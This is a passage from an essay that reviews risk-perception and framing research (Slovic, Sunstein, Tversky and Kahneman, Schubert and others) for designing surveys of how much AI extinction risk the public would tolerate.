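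A frequency can therefore lower the number people give while raising the alarm they feel about a given number. Slovic and colleagues attributed the alarm to frightening images, because "20 out of 100 patients" makes readers picture twenty people committing violence in a way that "20%" does not. It is unclear whether this applies to extinction. There is only one humanity, so a respondent told that extinction has a "1 in 100" chance has no group of a hundred to picture, unless they imagine a hundred Earths.

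The steps on the answer scale also mattered. Slovic and Monahan had seen this in an earlier study, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1994), in which young adults read descriptions of imaginary patients. In the later study, clinicians whose scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities gave lower estimates. Neither asking for frequencies nor teaching the clinicians how to make such judgements removed this effect. People probably treat the scale as a hint about which answers are reasonable. An answer of 1% looks very low on a slider from 0% to 100% but very high on a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million.

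### Per trip, per lifetime, per century

The time span of a question can change the answer even if people understand the number. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described the risk of driving either per trip or over a lifetime. A fatal accident occurs about once in 3.5 million car trips, which adds up to a chance of about 1 in 100 over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips. Around 10% of those who read the single-trip figure said they would wear seat belts more, compared with 39% of those who read the lifetime figure.

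Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, also found that people saw more danger in a house when they read its flood risk for a long period, such as 30 years, than for a single year. A flood risk of 1% a year comes to about 26% over 30 years, so the larger reaction is appropriate if people who read the one-year figure forget that they will live in the house for decades.

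For extinction, researchers can reverse the question and ask for a date. Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute, reports that the college graduates' median year for human extinction was 2500. If the risk is the same every year, an even chance of extinction by 2500 implies a chance of about 11% by 2100. The graduates' direct estimate was 5%, and their "1 in X" answer implies, on the same assumption, that humanity has an even chance of lasting another 800 million years. Someone who expects the risk to rise or fall could give some of these answers consistently, but it is difficult to imagine a pattern of risk that would reconcile all three.

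The graduates also gave a median estimate of 9 billion people yet to be born. At roughly 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in about 70 years, four centuries before the date they gave for extinction. A group's median answers need not be perfectly consistent, but this gap is so large that most respondents probably did not base all their answers on one picture of the future.

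The format of a question also affects AI researchers' forecasts of progress in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* describes a survey in which some researchers gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 25 or 50 years, and others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% or 90%. These are two ways of describing the same beliefs, but the choice between them affected the answers to every forecasting question.

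Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the effect again in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers asked for dates gave this an even chance within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the much-discussed 13-year drop in the overall forecast since the previous survey. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so the overall forecast averages the two.

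### Zeros, fifties and the middle of the public

In June 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to represent the US adult population. The mean was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. Any of these three figures could accurately be reported as "the public's estimate". An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

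The median is also more than seven times the 2% that the college graduates gave in the tournament survey, though both groups answered in percentages and were asked about the same year. The two surveys questioned different people at different times, and ChatGPT came out between them. Rethink Priorities also asked its respondents about a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and reading it could have raised their estimates. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers could depend heavily on how it posed the question and on the response options. In its previous survey, where the answer options were words instead of percentages, an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

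Surveys that let people write in any probability often get a surplus of answers at exactly 50%. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that many people who give this answer have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and mean that they don't know. Showing people a numbered scale from 0% to 100% reduced the surplus, presumably because it prompted them to think in numbers.

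Writing 50 to mean "no idea" does little damage when the question is about an election, because the true probability is often near 50% anyway, but it could be serious when the question is about extinction. If a fifth of respondents do this, they add 10 percentage points to the mean even if everyone else answers zero. The median would be less affected, but if a third of people have no idea, a third of the answers would still be far above what anyone believes. A "don't know" option would help, but the result would then exclude the people who chose it.

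### Whether experts are less affected

Grace and colleagues also tested three wordings of the extinction question. Each researcher who got the question saw only one wording, and all three covered human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
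| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

People gave higher answers when asked about extinction from losing control of an AI system than when asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction (people could also use AI to build a weapon, for example). The medians, 5% for the general question and 10% for the specific one, exaggerate the difference, because people like to answer 5% or 10% and the median jumps from one to the other. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, which is about 2.7 times the standard error and so unlikely to be chance. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Naming a cause probably helps people to imagine the outcome.

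The 100-year limit made little difference, which suggests either that the researchers were already thinking of this century or that they didn't pay much attention to the dates.

Another question asked the researchers to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. We might expect a figure higher than 16.2%, because this category is at least as broad as extinction and the researchers were told to assume that very powerful AI will arrive. The mean may have been lower because they also had to assign part of the 100% to good outcomes.

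These effects are modest. Grace and colleagues describe the extinction answers as mostly consistent, and a change from 5% to 10% is far smaller than one from 5% to 1 in 15 million. They suggest that expertise and quantitative training might make AI researchers less susceptible to the larger effect. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and took this as a sign that seeing a list of rare events would not radically lower those numbers.

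That last argument is weak, because people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and a high estimate in one format does not show that the estimate would stay high in another. The clinicians in the violence study were experts judging the kind of case they deal with at work, and both the format and the scale affected their judgments. I expect experts' answers to change less than the public's, mainly because many experts already have a number in mind, but how much less is unknown. It could be a factor of 2 or a factor of 1,000. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the list of examples on either the superforecasters or the experts.

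*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament barely changed either side's views. This suggests that argument has little effect on participants' estimates, but it doesn't show whether a new answer scale would change them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use short-run accuracy to decide which estimates to trust.

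### From estimates to limits

All of the extinction surveys above measured perceived probability. Answers about tolerated probability might vary less with question wording, because they express what people want, and people may know this better than they know the future. They could also vary more, because most people have heard others estimate the chance of disaster, but few have ever had to name the highest chance they would tolerate.

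Research on violence risk gives some reason to worry that number formats affect people's answers. *Communicating Violence Risk* describes research in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than when they read that violence was "20% likely". Some clinicians would evidently tolerate a 20% risk in one format and refuse the same risk in the other.

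Mixing formats could make AI look either far safer or far more dangerous than people will tolerate. Suppose people put the perceived probability at 1 in 30 million when asked for "1 in X", and the tolerated probability at 1% when asked for a percentage. They would appear to think AI is 300,000 times safer than it needs to be. If the formats were swapped, the same people might put the perceived probability at 2% and the tolerated probability at 1 in a million. They would then appear to think AI is 20,000 times too dangerous. The perceived figures are the medians from the tournament survey, but the tolerated figures are invented.

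Researchers could test this by randomly assigning both the format and the examples for each of the two questions. If the tolerated probability moved by a factor of thousands, it could not serve as a numerical limit on its own. But the perceived probability might move by the same factor, as the estimates for AI and for all causes did in the tournament survey. The survey could then still show whether people think the risk is above or below what they would tolerate.

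## Experiments on sensitivity to probability and to the number of deaths

People can understand a probability and still give it little weight. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment in which they might receive a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined that they might lose $20 instead. Some read that the chance was 1%, and others that it was 99%. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median answers:

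| Possible outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid losing $20 rose 18-fold, from $1 to $18, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose only about 1.4-fold, from $7 to $10. The $18 is close to the average loss at a 99% chance, which is $19.80. An average loss in dollars can't be calculated for a shock, but someone who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock should pay far less than $7 to avoid one that will almost certainly not happen.

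Sunstein, a legal scholar, uses the term probability neglect for reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. He thinks that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, its probability still affects people, but much less than standard theory predicts. If people react to extinction as these participants reacted to the shock, survey respondents would resist a 1% chance of extinction almost as much as a near-certainty.

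In a similar experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. Some students also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

| Cancer risk | Mean price, plain description | Mean price, vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $71 | $133 |
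| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the mean price by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that students underreacted to probability in general, since ten times the risk only about doubled the price across both descriptions.

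The answer options explain part of this. Students ticked one of seven amounts, and the highest was "$800 or more", so anyone who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not offer $1,000 to remove the larger one. But most answers were far below that maximum. With the plain description, the students' prices amount to $71 million per cancer prevented at the lower risk and $19 million at the higher. They probably chose an amount that seemed reasonable for protection against cancer, then adjusted it a little for the odds.

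Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later repeated the experiment with law students at Harvard and Chicago. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) reports that the vivid description raised the amount participants would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk from about $60 to about $210. With that description, a tenfold difference in the risk did not change the amount.

### A replication that failed

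Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When there was only a 1% chance of getting whichever prize they picked, 70% chose the kiss. This fits the idea that people who picture an exciting outcome pay less attention to its probability.

Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this choice with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. They found that 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The original result was probably a fluke of a very small sample, or at least depended on something that most of the new samples lacked.

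FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, the original article's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and marks it "failed". That verdict concerns the kiss and does not show that the shock prices would fail to replicate too. Sunstein and Zeckhauser found a similar result for shocks, in that the payment people wanted for risking one did not vary between a 1% chance and certainty.

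Better evidence comes from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), which compared each person's choices about drug side effects with the same person's choices about money. Forty students in Basel first said how much they would pay to avoid various side effects. They then chose between drugs that might cause those side effects, and between lotteries in which they might lose the amounts they had named.

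Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug carries a 15% chance of fever, and the other a 10% chance of insomnia. The average loss is 3 francs for the fever drug (15% of 20) and 2.50 for the insomnia drug (10% of 25), so the insomnia drug is the better choice. A student who ignores the probabilities and compares only the side effects will choose the fever drug.

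When the options' averages differed, students chose the better option 61% of the time for money and 49% of the time for drugs. They reversed their preference between a drug problem and its money version 46% of the time. Carelessness could explain some of these reversals, but Pachur and colleagues later recorded which information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between drugs.

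### Fear, or the lack of a price

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed a broader explanation. Most theories assume that people combine how bad an outcome is with how likely it is and act on the result. Loewenstein and colleagues argued that people also have an immediate emotional reaction to a risk, which can differ from their considered judgement and often drives what they do. A vivid picture of the outcome strengthens this reaction, but a change in the odds may hardly affect it.

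Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown to a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference. In another experiment, people said how much they would pay for risky investments and how worried they would feel. The amount they would pay depended on the probability of a loss, but their worry hardly did. Asking people what they would give up to reduce the risk from AI may therefore be a better way to learn how likely they think harm is than asking how worried they are.

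Emotion may not fully explain why people respond weakly to the probability of some outcomes. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, pointed out that money comes as a number, which people can easily combine with a probability. A shock or a side effect does not, so people may respond weakly to its probability even if it doesn't frighten them. Human extinction is frightening and has no obvious price, so both explanations predict a weak response to its probability. A calmer description should help if the cause is fear, but respondents need help with the calculation if the cause is the lack of a number.

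### Lives as numbers and as shares

People can also be insensitive to the size of a loss, giving nearly the same answer when the number of lives or goods at stake changes greatly. This is called scope insensitivity. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguished valuing something by calculation from valuing it by feeling. One endangered panda is enough to arouse sympathy, but four do not arouse four times as much. In one experiment, people offered more to save four pandas than one when dots represented the animals, but about the same when they saw pictures of pandas.

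In a 1997 study, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

The grant was the same size in both cases, so someone who cared only about the number of lives saved would have answered 9,000 both times, while someone who cared only about the share saved would have gone from 9,000 to 174,000, which is 60% of each group. The typical answer for the larger group was between these two numbers, but closer to 174,000. In effect, participants wanted the institute to save each life for about $1,100 when the disease affected fewer people and for about $100 when it affected more.

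Judging deaths as a share of the population could lead to odd answers about extinction. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who compares that number with the world's population will find it negligible, but might be appalled by a chemical plant expected to kill 8,000 people in a nearby city.

### Many deaths at once

Most people would probably say that one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Analysts sometimes represent this by giving an accident that kills N people a social cost proportional to

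N^α

If α is 1, only the total number of deaths counts. If α is above 1, society should spend more to prevent a single large accident than to prevent several small ones that kill as many people in total. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants in effect set α at 2, because the permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. They allow a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten or more people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100 or more.

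Experiments give this rule little support. Rheinberger's *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010) asked laypeople and hazard experts to evaluate risks that could kill between one and 100 people. Neither group wanted extra protection against the larger accidents. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the research and found more evidence against such a preference than for it.

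One possible reason is scope insensitivity. If the hundredth death in an accident troubles people less than the first, α is below 1, and they will do more to prevent the 100 separate deaths. Fairness may also matter, since nobody is singled out when everyone shares the same fate.

Yet the public does react strongly to large accidents. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based only on the number of deaths could explain this reaction, because people also treat an accident as a warning, as they did with Three Mile Island.

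If Rheinberger's results held for extinction, many people would see little difference between a steady toll of deaths and a small chance of killing everyone, with the same expected deaths. But the experiments asked about no more than 100 deaths, a loss that leaves society intact. The results may not hold when one possible outcome is that everyone dies.

### The last fifth of humanity

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed testing whether people see extinction as different in kind by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the war that killed everyone would end humanity's future.

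Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this in studies of 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. They changed the nuclear war to an unspecified catastrophe and the 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead.

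As Parfit expected, only a minority in each group chose the step from 80% to 100%: 23% of the British participants who answered this question, 19% of the Americans, and 37% of the Oxford students.

Scope insensitivity does not explain these answers. With a population of 8 billion, going from no catastrophe to 80% dead kills 6.4 billion people, and going from there to extinction kills another 1.6 billion. A participant who counts only deaths should say that the first step makes the bigger difference. One who chooses the second must also be giving weight to something else, such as the people who would have lived later or the loss of everything humanity has built.

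Schubert and colleagues gave other participants different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it sterilized people without killing them. In a third, participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction. In the "utopia" version, participants were told that humanity, if it survived, would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

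| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Loss of fertility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The figures are the shares who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater. Only the utopia version produced a clear majority. All the increases over the original version were statistically significant except the one for loss of fertility among Americans.

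The zebra and fertility versions suggest that people focus on the victims. When the victims are animals, or nobody dies, more people consider what losing a whole species would mean.

The utopia version describes a different future, so the change it produced is not a framing effect. Participants can consistently think that extinction would be a greater loss if the future were going to be wonderful. The version about long-term consequences is closer to a framing effect, because it more than doubled the share in both countries while adding little that participants could not have worked out themselves. Some of the increase may come from participants who took the instruction as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

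Schubert and colleagues think people might see extinction as uniquely bad if they reflected more. Participants who did better on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were somewhat more likely to take this view (odds ratios of 1.2 to 1.6). This is weak evidence, because people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways, and because the wording of the question had a larger effect.

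The researchers also recruited people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the original question about the two steps, 24 (86%) thought the step to extinction was greater, compared with about 20% of the public. The group was small, but the difference is large. People who work to prevent extinction may mean something different by it from the public whose consent they want. Two people could therefore tolerate the same probability of extinction while one is thinking of billions of deaths and the other of the whole human future.

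### When prevention becomes the top priority

Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports their five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median answer for how high the chance would have to be for prevention to come first was about 30%. Both medians are for the American participants, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*.

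The question was about the order of society's priorities, so this result does not show that Americans would tolerate a 30% chance of extinction. A hospital might rank cancer treatment above fire safety until the chance of a serious fire reached 30%. It would still spend money on sprinklers at 5%, and would refuse a contractor whose cheaper wiring added a 1% chance of burning the building down.

The participants' other answers support this reading. They thought society should greatly increase the resources it devotes to preventing extinction, even though their own estimate of its probability was far below 30%. They considered prevention one of several important issues. The question also mentioned no benefit in return for the risk, so it did not measure the probability they would tolerate.

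A threshold of priority can also change for reasons unrelated to extinction. If a war or an epidemic broke out, people might want a higher chance of extinction before they made preventing it the top priority, without being any more willing to let a company add to the risk. The threshold may also depend on whether people think money can reduce the risk. Someone who believes nothing can stop an asteroid will not make asteroids the top priority at a 30% chance of extinction, or even at 90%.

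The figure also seems to conflict with one of Schubert and colleagues' results. They asked 183 Americans whether funding work to reduce extinction risk was more or less important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.4 on a seven-point scale on which 4 meant equally important. People may say preventing extinction is more important when asked in general terms, but become more cautious when asked what would make it the highest priority.

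Coleman and colleagues found that arguments did little to change people's judgements of its relative importance, but Schubert and colleagues' participants changed their answers a good deal after a few sentences about the long term. The two results are compatible, because a reminder of the future may change how people compare two catastrophes without making them more willing to take money from schools.

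### Dividing money among extinction risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to imagine running an organization with $100 million to spend on three independent extinction risks. For each risk, participants saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that risk would reduce it. They had to divide the money to minimize the chance that any of the disasters would happen. The results cover 2,072 people who passed an attention check.

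Humanity has to survive all of these risks, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose there are only two risks, a pandemic that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving and an asteroid that it has an 80% chance of surviving. Spending the whole budget on one risk would raise the chance of surviving it by ten percentage points, and spending half would raise it by five.

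| Spending | Survives the pandemic | Survives the asteroid | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Everything on the asteroid | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Half on each | 15% | 85% | 12.75% |
| Everything on the pandemic | 20% | 80% | 16% |

The value of adding ten percentage points to humanity's chance of surviving an extinction risk depends on how high that chance already is. Going from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance of survival, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by only an eighth, so the two projects differ in value even though they look equally good in percentage points.

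A smaller gain in one survival chance can even do more for overall survival than a larger gain in another. Elga and colleagues give the example of survival chances of 4% and 40%, which are multiplied to get the overall chance. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% looks far more impressive but makes it only 3.2%.

The general rule is to divide each risk's survival chance by the number of points the whole budget would add to it, and favour the risk with the lowest result. In the table, the result is 10/10 = 1 for the pandemic and 80/10 = 8 for the asteroid. When the results are close, it is best to split the money.

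Participants spread their money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce substantially, but they didn't give enough extra to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues described the projects as raising the chance of survival instead of lowering the chance of disaster. They also calculated for some participants how much the full budget would multiply the chance of survival. Neither change improved the allocations.

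Elga and colleagues report that the average allocation was identical in all the versions, which was inevitable because the three shares always add up to the whole budget and so average one third. Better evidence of similarity is that allocations for the same problem had correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 between versions. Participants found the multiplying factors hard to follow. About 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about 34% in the other versions.

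The mistake matters mainly when the risks are very large. The experiment used survival chances from 1% to 99%, so in many of its scenarios extinction was very likely. Suppose instead that the pandemic has a 5% chance of killing everyone and the asteroid a 2% chance, and that the budget could reduce either risk by one percentage point. Humanity's chance of surviving both would be 94.08% if the money went to the pandemic and 94.05% if it went to the asteroid, so dividing it evenly would do almost no harm.

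Elga and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with the overall chance of extinction. The same advice would help with questions about tolerated probability, which could state the total risk from a series of AI systems instead of the risk from a single system.

### One in a thousand and one in a million

None of the experiments above compared people's willingness to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction for some benefit with their willingness to accept a one-in-a-million chance. The expected deaths are 8 million and 8,000, but studies of smaller dangers suggest that two halves of a sample, each asked about one of these chances, might give similar answers.

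Sunstein describes a study in which Kunreuther and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay for insurance. The average amount was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Most people have no experience that would help them judge such a number on its own, so they probably think of each risk as "small".

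In another set of experiments, Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which angers people, with reactions to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally from the ground. People responded to nuclear waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Changing the source from radon to nuclear waste raised their concern about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk, which is larger than the thousandfold difference between the two halves of the imaginary survey.

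Averages can also hide two kinds of respondent. In experiments on insurance against unlikely losses, people tended either to treat the risk as zero and offer to pay almost nothing, or to offer much more than the average loss. Similarly, one respondent might regard a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction as effectively zero, while another regards one in a million as a real threat. Their answers would show how likely a catastrophe must be before they stop ignoring it, rather than how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

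A survey that asks about a single small probability probably cannot be used to distinguish answers about one in a thousand from answers about one in a million. If the median limit given in response to an open question is "one in a million", we should not assume that people want the risk to be a thousand times lower than if the median were "one in a thousand", because they may have chosen a familiar phrase for "hardly any".

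People distinguish better between one in a million and one in a thousand when they see both numbers. Most know that one in a thousand is worse, but even then the amount they will pay for safety often differs little between the two. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people could distinguish small probabilities if they had detailed comparisons with other risks. However, comparisons may also suggest an answer, as the list of rare events in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey may have done. To check, researchers could vary the comparisons at random, and ask each person about one probability first and then about both. If many more people accepted one in a million than one in a thousand, and the gap remained when the comparisons changed, that would be some evidence that the survey measures a limit on the risk people will tolerate.

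## Experiments on how the choice is described

People can react strongly to a change of wording that leaves the risk unchanged, even when they barely react to a thousandfold difference in risk. The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programmes.

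| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. The share who took the sure option still differed by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

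They explained it with prospect theory, in which people treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for a little less than the one before. The wording of the first version encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count the people rescued, while the second encourages them to start from no deaths and count the losses. If, for illustration, the felt value of n lives is √n, the sure option in the first version is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so people choose the sure option. In the second version, the sure option is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth two thirds of −√600, or −16.3, so they choose the gamble.

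A survey could describe the medical benefits of AI as a gain ("AI would save 200,000 lives a year") or as a loss without it ("without AI, 200,000 people a year will go on dying"). If the disease result carries over, people would tolerate a higher probability of catastrophe after reading the second wording.

The framing effect in the disease problem may not carry over to small risks of extinction. The gamble in that problem fails two times in three, and *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* points out that framing effects on attitudes to risk change when probabilities are low, or when the outcomes are percentages instead of numbers of lives. According to prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight, so a 1% chance of extinction could matter a lot to them however the survey describes the benefit.

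The effect is real, though smaller than the 1981 figures suggest. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) ran the disease problem in 36 samples with over 6,000 people for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, an earlier project than *Many Labs 2*. Responses to the two versions differed by 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original study, which corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points instead of 50. The difference was statistically significant in 31 of the samples and reversed in none, and it hardly depended on the country or on whether people took part online.

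Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, tested whether framing sways people less when the choice feels real by asking 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 about loosening COVID restrictions in their own state. The gap between framings was only about 5 points and could have been chance. But most of the 11 estimates Gaines found from other attempts that year showed an effect at least as large as the one in the 36 samples. Gaines's respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID also had a larger gap (66% against 46%) than those who did not (54% against 48%). That comparison is weak because only 134 people were in the bereaved group, but it does not support the idea that being close to the danger protects people from framing.

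### Whether the two versions mean the same thing

In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel objected that people read the two versions as describing different outcomes. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, so it is reasonable to choose it in the first and the gamble in the second.

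Mandel asked 147 people how they read the numbers in the options. About 64% read them as "at least" that many and 30% as "exactly" that many, and those who read them as exact showed no framing effect. In another experiment, Mandel added the word "exactly" to the options. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. Adding "exactly" changed these figures to 59% and 43%, which halved the gap.

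Mandel's groups had only about 38 people each, so the reduction could easily have been chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" included. A colleague who runs a version with "exactly" in class every year had got 63% and 25% from the latest 250 students. The effect therefore persists when the numbers are unambiguous, though ambiguity may contribute to it.

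The versions also differ in the information they give about the sure option. They state both possible results of the gamble, but for the sure option they give only the number of people saved or only the number who die. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, adding the missing half ("and 400 people will not be saved") radically changes the result, and the effect vanished in most earlier studies that did this. DeKay and Dou (2024) found that some of the effect survived, but their comparison included only 97 people. DeKay (2026) repeated the work in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, with 1,697 American adults and four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The groups that read complete descriptions were large enough to reveal a small effect, and the framing effect was still there.

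The 50-point gap arises partly because the options are incompletely described, so it should be smaller in a survey that describes them fully. But a full description does not guarantee a neutral answer. Gaines told a third group both how many people would die and how many would be saved, and that group chose the sure option more often than either of the other groups, rather than at a rate in between, as we might have expected.

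Questions about extinction usually leave out far more than the disease problem does. "AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction" doesn't describe what happens in the other 99% of cases. One respondent may imagine cures for cancer and another mass unemployment, and the probabilities they say they would tolerate would then apply to different trade-offs.

### Conditional risks and complete protection

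Tversky and Kahneman also found that most respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When both probabilities were ten times smaller, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. This reversal bears directly on how people ask about AI.

A third version presented the same small risks in two stages. There was a 10% chance that the disease came from a dangerous virus. If it did, one programme would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. Overall, the choice was again between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100, but people chose as they had when the loss of 75 lives was certain. They seem to have ignored the first stage and judged the options as if the disease were certain to come from the dangerous virus.

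Many questions about AI have the same two stages. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will build a superintelligent AI this century, and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if built. These estimates imply a total risk of 2%. Respondents asked what risk they would tolerate "if superintelligent AI is built" may answer about the second stage alone. A reader who mistakes that answer for a limit on the total risk could be wrong by a factor of ten.

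Wording can also change how appealing a safety measure seems. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains. Similarly, a policy that "rules out AI-designed pandemics" should be more popular than one that "halves the risk of extinction from AI", even if both reduce the risk by the same amount. If a survey describes such a policy before asking what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate, the description could change their answers.

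### Benefits, comparisons and failing to act

Stating a technology's benefits can change how dangerous people think it is. In 2000, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power and compared their ratings before and after. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their rating of the risk, although they had learned nothing about the risk. The researchers proposed that people judge risk by their general feeling about a technology, which good news of any kind improves.

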